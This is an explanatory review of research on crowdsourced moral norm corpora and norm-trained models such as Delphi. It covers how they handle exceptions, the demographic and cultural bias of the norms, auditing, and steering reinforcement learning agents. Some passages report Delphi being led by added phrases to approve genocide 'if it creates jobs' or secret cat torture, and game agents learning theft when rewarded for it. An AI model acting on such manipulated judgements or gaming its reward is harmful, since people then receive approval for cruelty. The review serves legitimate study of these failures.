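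Writing updates was harder. Raters found that 68% of GPT-2 XL's updates had the intended effect, compared with 87% of those written by people. When asked to strengthen "It is wrong to kill an animal", one model wrote that you are trying to save the life of a child, which weakens the norm. For nearly 98% of the norms, BART's five best strengtheners and five best weakeners had at least one sentence in common. Such a model may identify topics that matter to a norm, but it doesn't distinguish details that strengthen the norm from those that weaken it.

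Later projects built on this work. *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) describes a system that draws a graph of how the facts in a case influence each other, then uses the graph to judge the update. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a model that asks for the missing fact. Given "lie to my friend", it should ask the question whose possible answers would most strengthen or weaken the default judgement. A good first question would be what the lie is about, since a surprise party and a hidden debt call for different verdicts. Asking is a sensible way to handle unforeseen exceptions because nobody has to list them in advance.

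Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, produced free-text exceptions on a much larger scale, mostly by machine. GPT-3 wrote contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, along with a reason for each. Setting a fire is fine at a barbecue, but worse in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to burn out of control. A second model, trained on human ratings, discarded the bad contexts. The researchers trained a small model with three billion parameters on the rest, had it write more contexts, filtered those and trained it again. The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101, and human raters accepted 85.9% of a sample.

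The reasons are an advantage over NormBank, because a person or model that knows why dry grass matters can work out that a hay barn matters too. The small model also produced a higher share of valid contexts than GPT-4 (86% versus 77%). But the filter that judged validity had also selected the small model's training data, so the result probably overstates its performance. The small model's mistakes included contexts that make no difference, such as "Staying up all night while in a relationship."

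Rao and colleagues criticise NormBank for forcing contexts into fixed categories, which they think narrows and fragments them. The criticism is partly fair, because a context can depend on someone's purpose, which doesn't fit neatly into any of SCENE's five parts. In their example, knowing where someone lives is more acceptable if the purpose is to help a person in need than if it is to spy on them. But when they sorted 200 of their own contexts by hand, the frequent types included people's roles, the time and the location, which SCENE covers well. The main addition was relationships between people. NormBank's categories therefore seem a reasonable guess at what exceptions are usually about.

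### How newer models respond to an exception

Both formats rely on a model changing its judgement when it reads a relevant fact, and recent models usually change it in the right direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 set-ups, including models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 series, on a part of Rudinger and colleagues' data that covers everyday scenes, not norms. A typical item of this kind, from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), is the guess that people sitting around a table are having a work meeting, which becomes much less likely once you learn that they are toddlers. Each model gave a probability before and after reading the new fact. In every set-up, the probability moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points.

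Nobody knows whether those amounts are right, because the original workers recorded only the direction of each shift. The amount also depended on phrasing. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the models' judgements shifted less when the prompt introduced the fact with "Someone said that" than when it presented it as something learned. A smaller shift is sensible for hearsay, but it means someone who adds an exception in plain language can predict the direction of the shift better than its size.

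A model can also recognise an exception and then fail to act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models default rules about made-up things, so that they could not rely on what they already knew, and then revealed exceptions one at a time. When an exception overturned a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the new fact as weakening it 95% of the time but changed its conclusion only 20% of the time. GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, changed its conclusion in 3.5% of such cases. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the problem in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, but GPT-5-mini was also using reasoning, so reasoning does not always prevent it. These models are no longer the strongest, and rules about familiar things may be easier to apply. The result still matters for inspectability, because a log showing that a model noticed an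 exception would not show that the exception changed its decision.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared how 22 models and people judged moral rules such as "Do not kill" when details were added to a scenario. The details described the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives of the person deciding. Most of the resulting shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted too, but they responded most to family ties, while the majority of models responded most to benefits. Models that agreed with people about the plain cases did not necessarily agree with them about what the added details should change. The human survey covered only 132 people and 20 scenarios, but the results suggest that testing a model on bare rules of thumb reveals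 little about how it will treat their exceptions.

A system that applies norms also has to reject bad reasons for breaking them. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) keeps a workplace norm fixed and varies the reasons for breaking it. In one scenario, a company refuses to build custom features for individual customers, and a large customer threatens to leave unless it gets one. The reasons for an exception include an executive's private permission and a bonus for the employee who decides. The more advanced models mostly made the same decisions as people, except that people were much more likely to break the norm for a personal reward.

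Irrelevant details are a subtler problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often small changes to a story about a personal conflict reversed a model's verdict on who was in the wrong. Changes designed to sway the verdict, such as adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", reversed it in about 9% to 12% of cases. Trivial changes, such as mentioning that the day was unusually warm, reversed it in 7% to 8%. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. A program that applied NormBank's entries literally would ignore the warm day unless somebody had written a constraint about temperature, but it would also miss relevant details that no constraint covered, such as the hearse in front of the limousine.

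## How reliable are the entries, and whose norms are they?

A norm corpus works like a survey of the norms people hold, and it can mislead for the same reasons: respondents answer carelessly, or the researchers ask an unrepresentative group. Being able to read the entries is only a partial safeguard, because a reader can understand a norm without noticing that its author made a mistake or that few people elsewhere share it.

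### Who wrote the norms

Forbes and colleagues report that the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 came from 137 workers, an average of more than 2,000 each. Of the workers, 89% identified as white and 7%, or about ten people, as Black. Women made up 55%, and 39% were in their thirties. About 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Nearly two-thirds had no children, so most of the rules about raising children probably came from people who had none. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to the English-speaking cultures of North America, but even there the corpus depends on a few people for the norms of any minority.

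Because 400 of the rules have labels from 50 workers each, it was possible to test whether a worker's background affects the labels. Women, city dwellers, people with more education and people in Democratic-leaning states expected slightly more of the public to agree with a judgement. The effects were small, and the largest, for gender, had a regression coefficient of about 0.1. But the workers were a fairly uniform group, so little can be inferred about how people from elsewhere would have answered. The social judgement label also leaves out some disagreement by design, because workers recorded how bad the rule's author thought the action was, not how bad they thought it was. Those who disagreed could show it only by lowering their estimate of how many people would agree.

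Ziems and colleagues describe NormBank's workers as English speakers living in the United States in 2022. They surveyed the workers' political leanings and moral views, and published the answers with the norms. NormBank's menus list 195 countries, so a worker could write an entry about a country they had never visited.

The largest collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million judgements, but it adds judgements from fewer new people than its size suggests. Jiang and colleagues used it to train Delphi, and it is a different resource from NormBank. About 1.5 million of the judgements come from Social Chemistry 101. Many are rewordings. For example, a program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new sentence as false. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the original workers, so the demographic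 table in the 2025 Delphi paper consists of excerpts from the papers behind the source datasets. They describe the workers as mainly educated, white and American.

### Are the entries correct?

Ziems and colleagues had other people judge a sample of NormBank's entries:

| Question for the judges | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the label correct under these constraints? | 55.0% |
| Can all the constraints be true at the same time? | 82.5% |
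| Is the constraint relevant, without being redundant? | 81.7% |
| Does the constraint help express a rule or expectation? | 72.9% |

The 55% looks alarming for a reference work. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in age, profession and worldview. In their example, one annotator marked honouring your ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, probably because they knew the tradition of Pithi Srang Preah. Another, who apparently didn't know it, marked it as unexpected. They disagreed because one of them lacked a fact, not because they held rival norms, and an annotator who lacks such a fact would reject a correct entry.

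This explanation can account for only part of the 45% that judges did not find correct. In 17.5% of the sample, the constraints could not all be true together, which has little to do with culture. Joining alternatives with AND instead of OR, as in the shrimp question, produces such contradictions. If judges marked all of these entries as incorrect, the contradictory entries make up nearly two-fifths of the failures.

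Only 24% of NormBank's norms mention an attribute such as country, religion, gender or age bracket. If the sample resembled the whole, unfamiliar customs of particular groups could explain at most about half of the failures, even if judges had rejected every norm that mentions one of these attributes. People can also disagree about ordinary matters, such as whether a barista may chat with a customer.

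The emphasis on unusual circumstances and the bonus for extra constraints probably also lowered the score, because both make an entry harder to judge. Entries from the language model BART all passed the consistency test, but they averaged only 1.6 constraints, compared with 2.7 for the workers' entries, so they had less room for contradiction.

The published percentages don't show exactly how much of the 45% is error and how much is disagreement. The individual votes would help, since unanimous rejections point to errors and split votes to disagreement. Based on the available figures, a good part of the 45% is probably error, so anyone editing NormBank should expect to find broken entries as well as contested ones.

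Workers marked about 2% of the rules in Social Chemistry 101 as confusing, vague or low in quality. That figure isn't comparable with NormBank's, because a clear rule can still be wrong.

### Do other people agree with the corpus?

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested Social Chemistry 101 on a wider public. They had 612 volunteers from many countries rate the acceptability of 300 items from the corpus, chosen partly for being controversial. For each group of volunteers, they calculated the correlation between the group's average ratings and the corpus's labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The table shows some of the results by the country where volunteers had lived longest, using the study's group names.

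| Group | Number of ratings | Agreement within group | Correlation with corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| African Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the corpus aligns best with young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. However, the raw figures exaggerate the differences between groups. The English-speaking group supplied about 28 ratings per item and the Latin American group about one. A single rating is much noisier than an average of 28, and noise lowers a correlation even when two groups hold the same views.

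A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If ρ is the agreement between individual raters, the reliability R of an average of k ratings is:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by √R. Using alpha in place of ρ, R is about 0.97 for the English-speaking group and 0.33 for the Latin American one. Dividing by √R gives corrected correlations of 0.77 and 0.78, so the gap disappears. The correction is crude and gives impossible values above 1 for some groups, but it shows that the ranking of countries is unreliable.

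The gap between native and non-native English speakers is more robust to the same correction, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.62 before it and 0.77 and 0.68 after. Some of the remaining difference may come from misread English rather than different norms. But everyone in the study could read English and chose to take part in online research, so people outside that group may differ more from the corpus.

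People also disagree within a culture. Volunteers from English-speaking countries reached an alpha of only 0.51 among themselves on these items, so no choice of workers would have produced labels that everyone in the United States accepts.

### What happens to minority views

Researchers often resolve disagreement by averaging answers or taking a vote, and both methods work against minorities. In the study by Santy and colleagues, women on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad, while men rated it as okay, so an overall average would depend on the share of respondents who were men.

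A vote is harsher. If a share p of the possible judges holds a view and three of them vote at random, the view wins with this probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A view that 10% of people hold would appear in 10% of individual answers but in only 2.8% of the labels chosen by vote. Larger panels reduce that share further. Santy and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each person's answer instead of only the combined label.

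In Social Chemistry 101, a single worker can add a rule without a vote. An unpopular rule can stay in the corpus with a low estimate of how many people would agree with it. This is a sensible design, but the worker making that estimate will usually belong to the majority and may know little about how common the view is in other communities.

Having one author write all the rules for a situation can also make them one-sided. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, wanted rules that would support either side in disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. They found that many situations had few rules and that most of these had rules for only one side, though they don't give percentages. The ban on writing a rule and then its inverse probably contributed. Someone who looks up one of these one-sided disputes in the corpus would see no sign that anyone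 takes the other side.

Lee and Goldwasser filled the gap by reversing the judgement in existing rules and keeping the action, until each situation had five rules. In one situation, the narrator asks someone at the gym to stop talking to them. Reversing its rule "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends" would make this not okay, which few people believe. Someone who actually disagreed with the narrator would more likely argue that they could have put on headphones. In Lee and Goldwasser's experiment, the rules barely helped a model predict how individual Reddit users would judge a dispute, raising its score from 60.8 to 61.1, where random guessing scored 48.8.

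### Norms that go out of date

Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly NormBank's entries become unreliable. An example norm from the guidelines for Social Chemistry 101 illustrates the risk: "It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost." By the time the workers finished in May 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic had made this inconsiderate in most places.

Laws change too. The form asked workers how legal an action is where they live, and several American states have legalised recreational cannabis since 2020. A label that was right for the worker's state at the time may now be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell that from a sentence like "You shouldn't smoke weed."

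Santy and colleagues collected their ratings two to three years after the original labels, and English speakers still largely agreed with the corpus. This suggests that most of the norms had not reversed, but without a similar test from 2020 we can't tell how much had changed. Asking new volunteers about the same 300 items every few years would be an easy way to measure how the labels age.

### Norms from other countries

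Several recent projects collect norms by country. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful about where a norm applies, and labels each of its 3,323 norms as either universal or specific to a culture. The 2,348 culture-specific norms cover 49 countries and come from existing collections and a survey of researchers in those countries. One is the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls a funeral rite. Three annotators reviewed every candidate norm, and Liang and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the candidates because fewer than two annotators confirmed the proposed label. The annotators who reviewed culture-specific norms had first-hand experience of the culture.

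The 975 universal norms are more questionable. Some come from human-rights documents, but 647 come from safety and ethics benchmarks. One source, Social Chemistry 101, warns that judgements do not always hold universally and gives the example of greeting people with a kiss on the cheek, which varies between cultures. Annotators with broad cross-cultural backgrounds checked the universal norms too, which should have removed the most local ones.

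Other projects have a model write the norms and people check them. *VideoNorms* (2025) has 511 candidate pairs of a norm and a video clip for the United States and 500 for China. In a pilot, annotators who wrote norms from scratch disagreed a lot and tired quickly, so the researchers had a model propose norms instead. They acknowledge that this favours correctness over coverage. For *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students from each of six countries reviewed model-generated norms, with agreement of at least 0.9.

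High agreement of this kind is weak evidence, because reviewers can only approve norms that the model generated. The experiment by Malle's group also suggested that people readily approve norms they would not have thought of themselves.

The newer collections also reuse norms from earlier ones. *NormViz* (2026) takes its norms for 16 countries from three earlier benchmarks, CulturalBench, NormAd and SafeWorld. *CRISP* (2026) combines norms from CulturalBench, NormAd and a dataset called FORK, 1,629 in total after removing duplicates. An error in NormAd could therefore appear in both *NormViz* and *CRISP*, and a reader might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

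All these collections are small. *NormGenesis* (2025) has 360 norms, with ten in each of 12 categories for each language (English, Korean and Chinese). ScopeBench has about 48 specific norms per country, whereas Social Chemistry 101 has 451 rules that mention smoking. Sorting norms by country also repeats the problem of majority voting on a larger scale, because a country's list tends to hold the customs of its largest group.

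### What an audit can find

Reading every rule in Social Chemistry 101 at ten seconds each would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, so in practice an auditor has to use searches and samples.

About 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique, so some 32,000 repeat another rule word for word. Repetition may show that a norm comes to mind often, so it isn't necessarily a fault. But it matters to anyone editing the corpus, because deleting one copy of a rule changes little if the others remain. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but paraphrases are harder to catch because they share few words.

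Contradictions are hard to find for the same reason. A program can use the separate action field to list actions that some rules approve of and others condemn. But it would probably miss the conflict between "You shouldn't smoke weed" and the rule that a little recreational smoke is fine in some places, because the two rules describe the action differently. A language model could find such pairs, but then the audit would depend on the model's reading of the norms.

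NormBank is easier to check in this respect because most of its constraints come from a shared scheme. An auditor can, for example, pull out all entries that mention religion. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the people affected by a norm should have control over auditing it. However, their paper puts the total at 155,000 norms in most places and at 169,000 in the note on identity attributes.

By checking 400 randomly chosen entries with reliable judges, an auditor can estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. But a sample that size is likely to miss rare, serious faults. If one rule in 10,000 were dangerous, Social Chemistry 101 would contain about 29 dangerous rules, and the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any of them.

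Missing norms are the hardest problem to audit because there is no entry to read. A text search would quickly show whether NormBank has an entry on Pithi Srang Preah, but only someone who had heard of the custom would think to search for it. An auditor therefore needs an independent list of norms to compare with the corpus, and the culture-specific collections can serve as a start.

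## What happens when a model is trained on the norms?

After training, a model trained on a corpus of norms relies only on its weights. Someone can correct a faulty rule in the corpus in seconds, but the correction has no effect unless it reaches the model. The best-documented example of such a model is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021. A user typed in a situation, such as "mowing the lawn late at night", and Delphi returned a short verdict, in this case "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built, and a revised account appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

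### From rules to questions and answers

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, consists of about 1.7 million inputs, each paired with a judgement. Jiang and colleagues built it from existing collections, without collecting new judgements, and wrote templates that turned the entries into things a user might type.

| Source | Pairs | Typical input |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, actions | 971,620 | "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" |
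| Social Chemistry 101, whole rules | 477,514 | "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" |
| Scruples | 28,296 | two actions to compare |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | posting an offensive joke |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 20,948 | "I used the food with permission" |

Workers on Social Chemistry 101 had already split each rule into an action and a judgement, so a program could take the action "change plans if there's a good reason", keep "it's okay" as the answer, and produce four inputs: the action alone, the action as a question, and both again with the original situation attached. Moral Stories also includes the person's intention, which allows six inputs per action. Its 12,000 stories, with two actions each, yield 144,000 pairs of input and answer.

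The yes-or-no format used the whole rules, both in their original form and with the judgement reversed. For example, the correct answer to the reversed rule "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is "No, it's ok". The program also varied the grammar and punctuation so that Delphi would learn to treat "ate pizza" and "eating pizza" alike.

A single rule can therefore account for six pairs. The conversion also dropped most of the labels workers had added to their rules. It kept the social judgement, reduced to three options (good, discretionary and bad), but not the estimate of how many people would agree, so training gave the same weight to a rule its author expected few people to share as to one that nearly everyone accepts.

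Jiang and colleagues included Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts labeled for offensiveness, to counteract prejudice in the other sources. They wanted Delphi to learn from it, for example, that it is "problematic" to say that we shouldn't lower our standards just to hire women.

### What the training does

The researchers started from Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had extra training on common-sense quizzes. They then trained it further on the Norm Bank. Starting from plain T5 gave almost the same results.

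Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, write out the usual goal of such training. If sₙ is the nth situation in the data and jₙ the judgement that goes with it, training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to that judgement in that situation. A pair adds a lot to the sum when this probability is low, so training raises the probability.

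Suppose 100 workers judged the same situation, and 70 called it rude and 30 called it okay. If the model gives "rude" probability p and "okay" probability 1 − p, the contribution of these judgments to the training loss is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. The model can therefore represent the disagreement as a probability. But a user who sees only the most probable answer, "it's rude", doesn't learn that 30 workers disagreed.

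### Agreement with people

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on situations and statements from the Norm Bank that they had kept out of training, and showed its answers to crowdworkers. Three workers rated whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The workers accepted 91.2% of the verdicts on situations and 94.3% of the yes-or-no answers, which average to the headline figure of 92.8%. Delphi matched the original labels less often, picking the right one of the three options (good, discretionary or bad) 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common label.

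Jiang and colleagues report 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. The comparison gives Delphi an advantage, because Delphi had trained on 1.4 million pairs made with the same templates. It had learned the labelling conventions, such as that eating apples is "discretionary" rather than "good", while GPT-4 had to guess them.

The results for GPT-3 suggest how much such conventions matter. It matched 60.2% of the labels without examples and about 76% with 30 examples in the prompt, although its weights had not changed. Delphi still scored much higher on the same measure, at about 96%. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, so we can infer little about today's models from this gap.

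An experiment with less training data also suggests that much of the knowledge came from T5. The researchers trained a smaller version of T5 on 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or roughly 1,400 pairs, and got 86.9% accuracy. The full set gave 93.2%, so a thousand times more data cut the errors by about half. Most of the correct verdicts needed only a small sample of the norms.

The kind of example mattered too. The smaller model reached 87.1% when trained only on bare actions such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of the data. It reached 89.7% with a seventh as many examples when these also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". This supports the idea that circumstances are worth recording, which is the premise of NormBank, the corpus of norms with explicit constraints.

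### Situations built to change the verdict

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by hand, adding or changing details to test whether Delphi's verdicts would change accordingly. Delphi classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It classified speaking loudly in a library as rude, but okay if the library is on fire, and rude again if you lied to others about the fire. To cover the library cases with formulas, an engineer would have had to define symbols for the fire and the lie.

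Delphi's accuracy was 88.7%. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30. The published lead of 16.1 points compares Delphi with the lower GPT-3 score, and its lead over the higher score is 13.3 points. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time.

These results are the best evidence that training on norms can produce sensible verdicts in situations no crowdworker wrote about. They are limited because the developers chose the test's details themselves and may have favoured the kinds of exception they expected a model to handle.

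Delphi's training also helped with related tasks. After training on a few hundred more examples, Delphi detected hate speech somewhat better than T5 trained on the same examples (an F1 of 82.3 versus 79.1 out of 100). In another experiment, GPT-2 proposed five candidates for each next sentence of a short story, and Delphi's scores determined which one to use. Raters found that these stories showed more care for others than stories chosen for their cheerful tone. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games.

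### Where the verdicts went wrong

The public sent Delphi's online demo more than four million queries, and some of the answers were appalling. Delphi rated genocide as wrong but performing genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions could reverse Delphi's verdict on a terrible one. Other errors had no obvious pattern. Delphi rated killing a bear and killing a cute bear as wrong but misjudged killing an ugly bear. It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay.

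Small differences in numbers could also change Delphi's output. It classed practising drums as acceptable at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. Nobody chose that cut-off, and people can find it only by trying different times. In a formula about quiet hours, someone chooses the cut-off, perhaps badly, and anyone can look it up and change it.

Delphi gave correct answers about some customs from outside the United States, perhaps because of T5's original training text. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labeled the greeting as okay in Qatar, which the researchers count as an error. And it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. A missing norm is harder to notice in a trained model than in the corpus, because the model produces an answer anyway, while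 someone who searches the corpus for left hands and finds nothing can see the gap.

To look for prejudice more systematically, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right, so they counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.1% for statements about social and economic status, including those about poor and homeless people, and zero for those about gender and sexual orientation.

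When the researchers changed the wording to "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 statements. The original wording is ambiguous, because someone who denies that people in North Korea "have" a certain right may be endorsing the situation or merely describing it. Jiang and colleagues counted both as bias, along with misreadings of the sentence, which they found hard to separate from prejudice. The lower figure is therefore probably a better estimate of outright prejudice, though the remaining errors included statements about homeless people and North Koreans.

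### Repair by adding data

Delphi may have learned to say that homeless people lack a right without any such rule appearing in its training data, so Jiang and colleagues could not correct it by deleting a rule. They collected more judgements instead. They selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality, and showed them to crowdworkers together with Delphi's answers. At least three workers checked each answer and corrected it if they thought it wrong. The researchers added the resulting 200,000 pairs to the Norm Bank, keeping the different answers where workers disagreed, and trained a new model, Delphi+.

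The table shows the error rates on the human-rights statements, in the wording with "have".

| People described by | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Social and economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The repair worked overall, without noticeably reducing accuracy on the Norm Bank. But it took 200,000 judgements to remove about 50 of the 105 errors in the test, although the new data presumably improved many answers outside it too. Errors about social and economic status fell by two-thirds, while those about continents fell by less than a quarter. Errors about religion doubled, which may mean only one more wrong answer, but it illustrates that new data can change verdicts unintentionally.

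The crowdworkers still supplied the judgements, but the researchers decided which topics needed more judgements. That choice reflects a view about what Delphi ought to say, so the project may no longer have been only describing people's opinions.

### Does a verdict describe or prescribe?

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive. On this view, "it's rude" is a prediction of what people like the crowdworkers would say, and users are free to disagree. Critics soon objected, beginning with Talat, Blix and colleagues in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which they later developed into the 2022 paper.

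Their central argument is that a moral judgement is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever data it comes from. On this view, a corpus may be a good record of what most of these workers consider rude, but a model that turns that record into the verdict "It's rude" is judging the action itself. Issuing such judgements to the public, they argue, creates and reinforces norms.

Talat and colleagues add that a typical opinion is no guide to what is right. The average of fairgoers' guesses at an ox's weight can be very close because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral questions have no comparable measurement. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice. Past majorities accepted slavery, and societies came to reject it through argument. With Delphi, there is nobody to argue with. The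 crowdworkers could defend what they wrote, but they don't control the new verdicts that a model derives from it.

They also doubt that the Norm Bank is a record of moral opinion. One of Delphi's answers is that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is sensible health advice. Another is that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule. The short verdicts don't show these differences. Social Chemistry 101 has a category label that separates morality from advice, but Delphi's answers don't include it.

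In the revised preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that reporting a common opinion does not mean endorsing it. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Getting from "most people think so" to "you should do so" takes a further argument, which they say they do not make. The demo carried a warning against using its answers as advice.

The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey names its population and gives percentages, so readers can see if, say, a third of respondents disagreed, but Delphi does neither. An answer such as "about three-quarters of American crowdworkers would call this rude" would have been closer to a survey, and the workers' estimates of agreement could have helped Delphi learn to give one. The comparison also fails when a program acts on Delphi's verdicts, for example by using its scores to choose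 the next sentence of a story, because a prediction about opinion then determines what happens before any reader can disagree.

The reply also addresses consistency. Talat and colleagues had argued that varied and conflicting judgements are welcome in a description, but that a system of ethics built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure in which a theorist collects many people's judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that explain them. In 1971 he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". People may revise a principle that clashes with a judgement they hold firmly, or give up a common judgement that turns out to be a prejudice. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgements fit together reflective equilibrium. The initial judgements can conflict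 because the process is meant to resolve such conflicts.

This is a good answer to the charge that conflicting data are useless for ethics. It is a weaker defence of Delphi's verdicts because, as its developers acknowledge, Delphi carries out only the first half of the procedure. In reflective equilibrium, someone who gives up a judgement can say which principle it conflicted with, whereas training reconciles conflicting judgements by adjusting weights, without producing reasons. The human-rights test comes closer to Rawls's idea because it checks crowdsourced opinion against an independent principle. But the researchers treated disagreement with that principle as an error, which they admit is a prescriptive standard.

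### Tracing a verdict to a norm

Researchers can still read the norms that went into Delphi. They can download the Norm Bank after filling in a request form, search it for prejudice and see which topics it neglects. However, reading the training data is different from reading the norms the model applies.

Delphi's verdict that drumming at 12:30pm is rude comes without a reference to any of the norms it was trained on. A search of the Norm Bank for "drum" might well turn up a rule against noisy practice, but that rule may not have caused the verdict. T5, the model underlying Delphi, had already learned from a large amount of text before it was trained on any of these norms. Training on the Norm Bank then adjusted the same weights for every pair, including those about pizza and boxing gyms.

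The most direct way to check whether a training pair affected a verdict would be to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the verdict changes. Training took about 72 hours, so checking each of the 1.4 million pairs would take more than 11,000 years on the same hardware. Statistical methods can estimate the influence of training examples with less computation, but for Delphi they would probably identify many pairs that each had a tiny effect. Removing any one of them would rarely change the verdict, because its rewordings and many similar rules would remain.

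Editing a norm raises the same problem. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, changing the definition of early morning changes exactly the decisions that depend on it. To change a norm in Delphi, an engineer would have to find all the pairs made from it, correct them, retrain the model and test whether the answers had changed as intended. Jiang and colleagues themselves call Delphi an "otherwise opaque neural model", and they experimented with adding symbolic rules to make its verdicts easier to trace.

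Changing the data in bulk is more effective, as Delphi+ showed. An engineer who adds thousands of judgements about poor and homeless people can reasonably expect fewer errors about them, but cannot predict which verdicts will change.

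## Can a norm-trained model steer an agent that learns from reward?

Delphi only returns verdicts, but a program can use them to control another program's actions. Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on what the agent learns, so an agent learns to steal a painting if the game gives points for taking it and none for leaving it on the wall.

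Text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open window", often reward immoral actions. In *Zork I*, the player breaks into a house and earns points on reaching the kitchen. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 of these games, published by Infocom in the 1980s, into a test bed called Jiminy Cricket. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code, marking the places where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

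The labels are meant only for scoring. Nobody could label every step of a real task in advance, so the agent needs another source of knowledge about right and wrong, such as a model trained on norms.

### Changing the reward or the choice

A norm model can influence this kind of agent in three places:

- Reward shaping changes the reward. The agent loses points for an action that the norm model classes as bad.
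- Policy shaping changes the choice. The agent learns from the game's points as usual, but the norm model marks down bad actions just before the agent picks one.
- Action filtering changes the set of actions the agent considers, so that bad ones seldom come up.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried an early form of the first two in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. Their norm model, which they call a normative prior, learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. They tested it in three small text worlds. In one, a post office clerk earns points by stamping forms and earns fewer if they stop to help people.

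One of their versions of reward shaping multiplies the game's reward by the difference between the classifier's scores for good and bad behaviour:

R = R_game × (L_good − L_bad)

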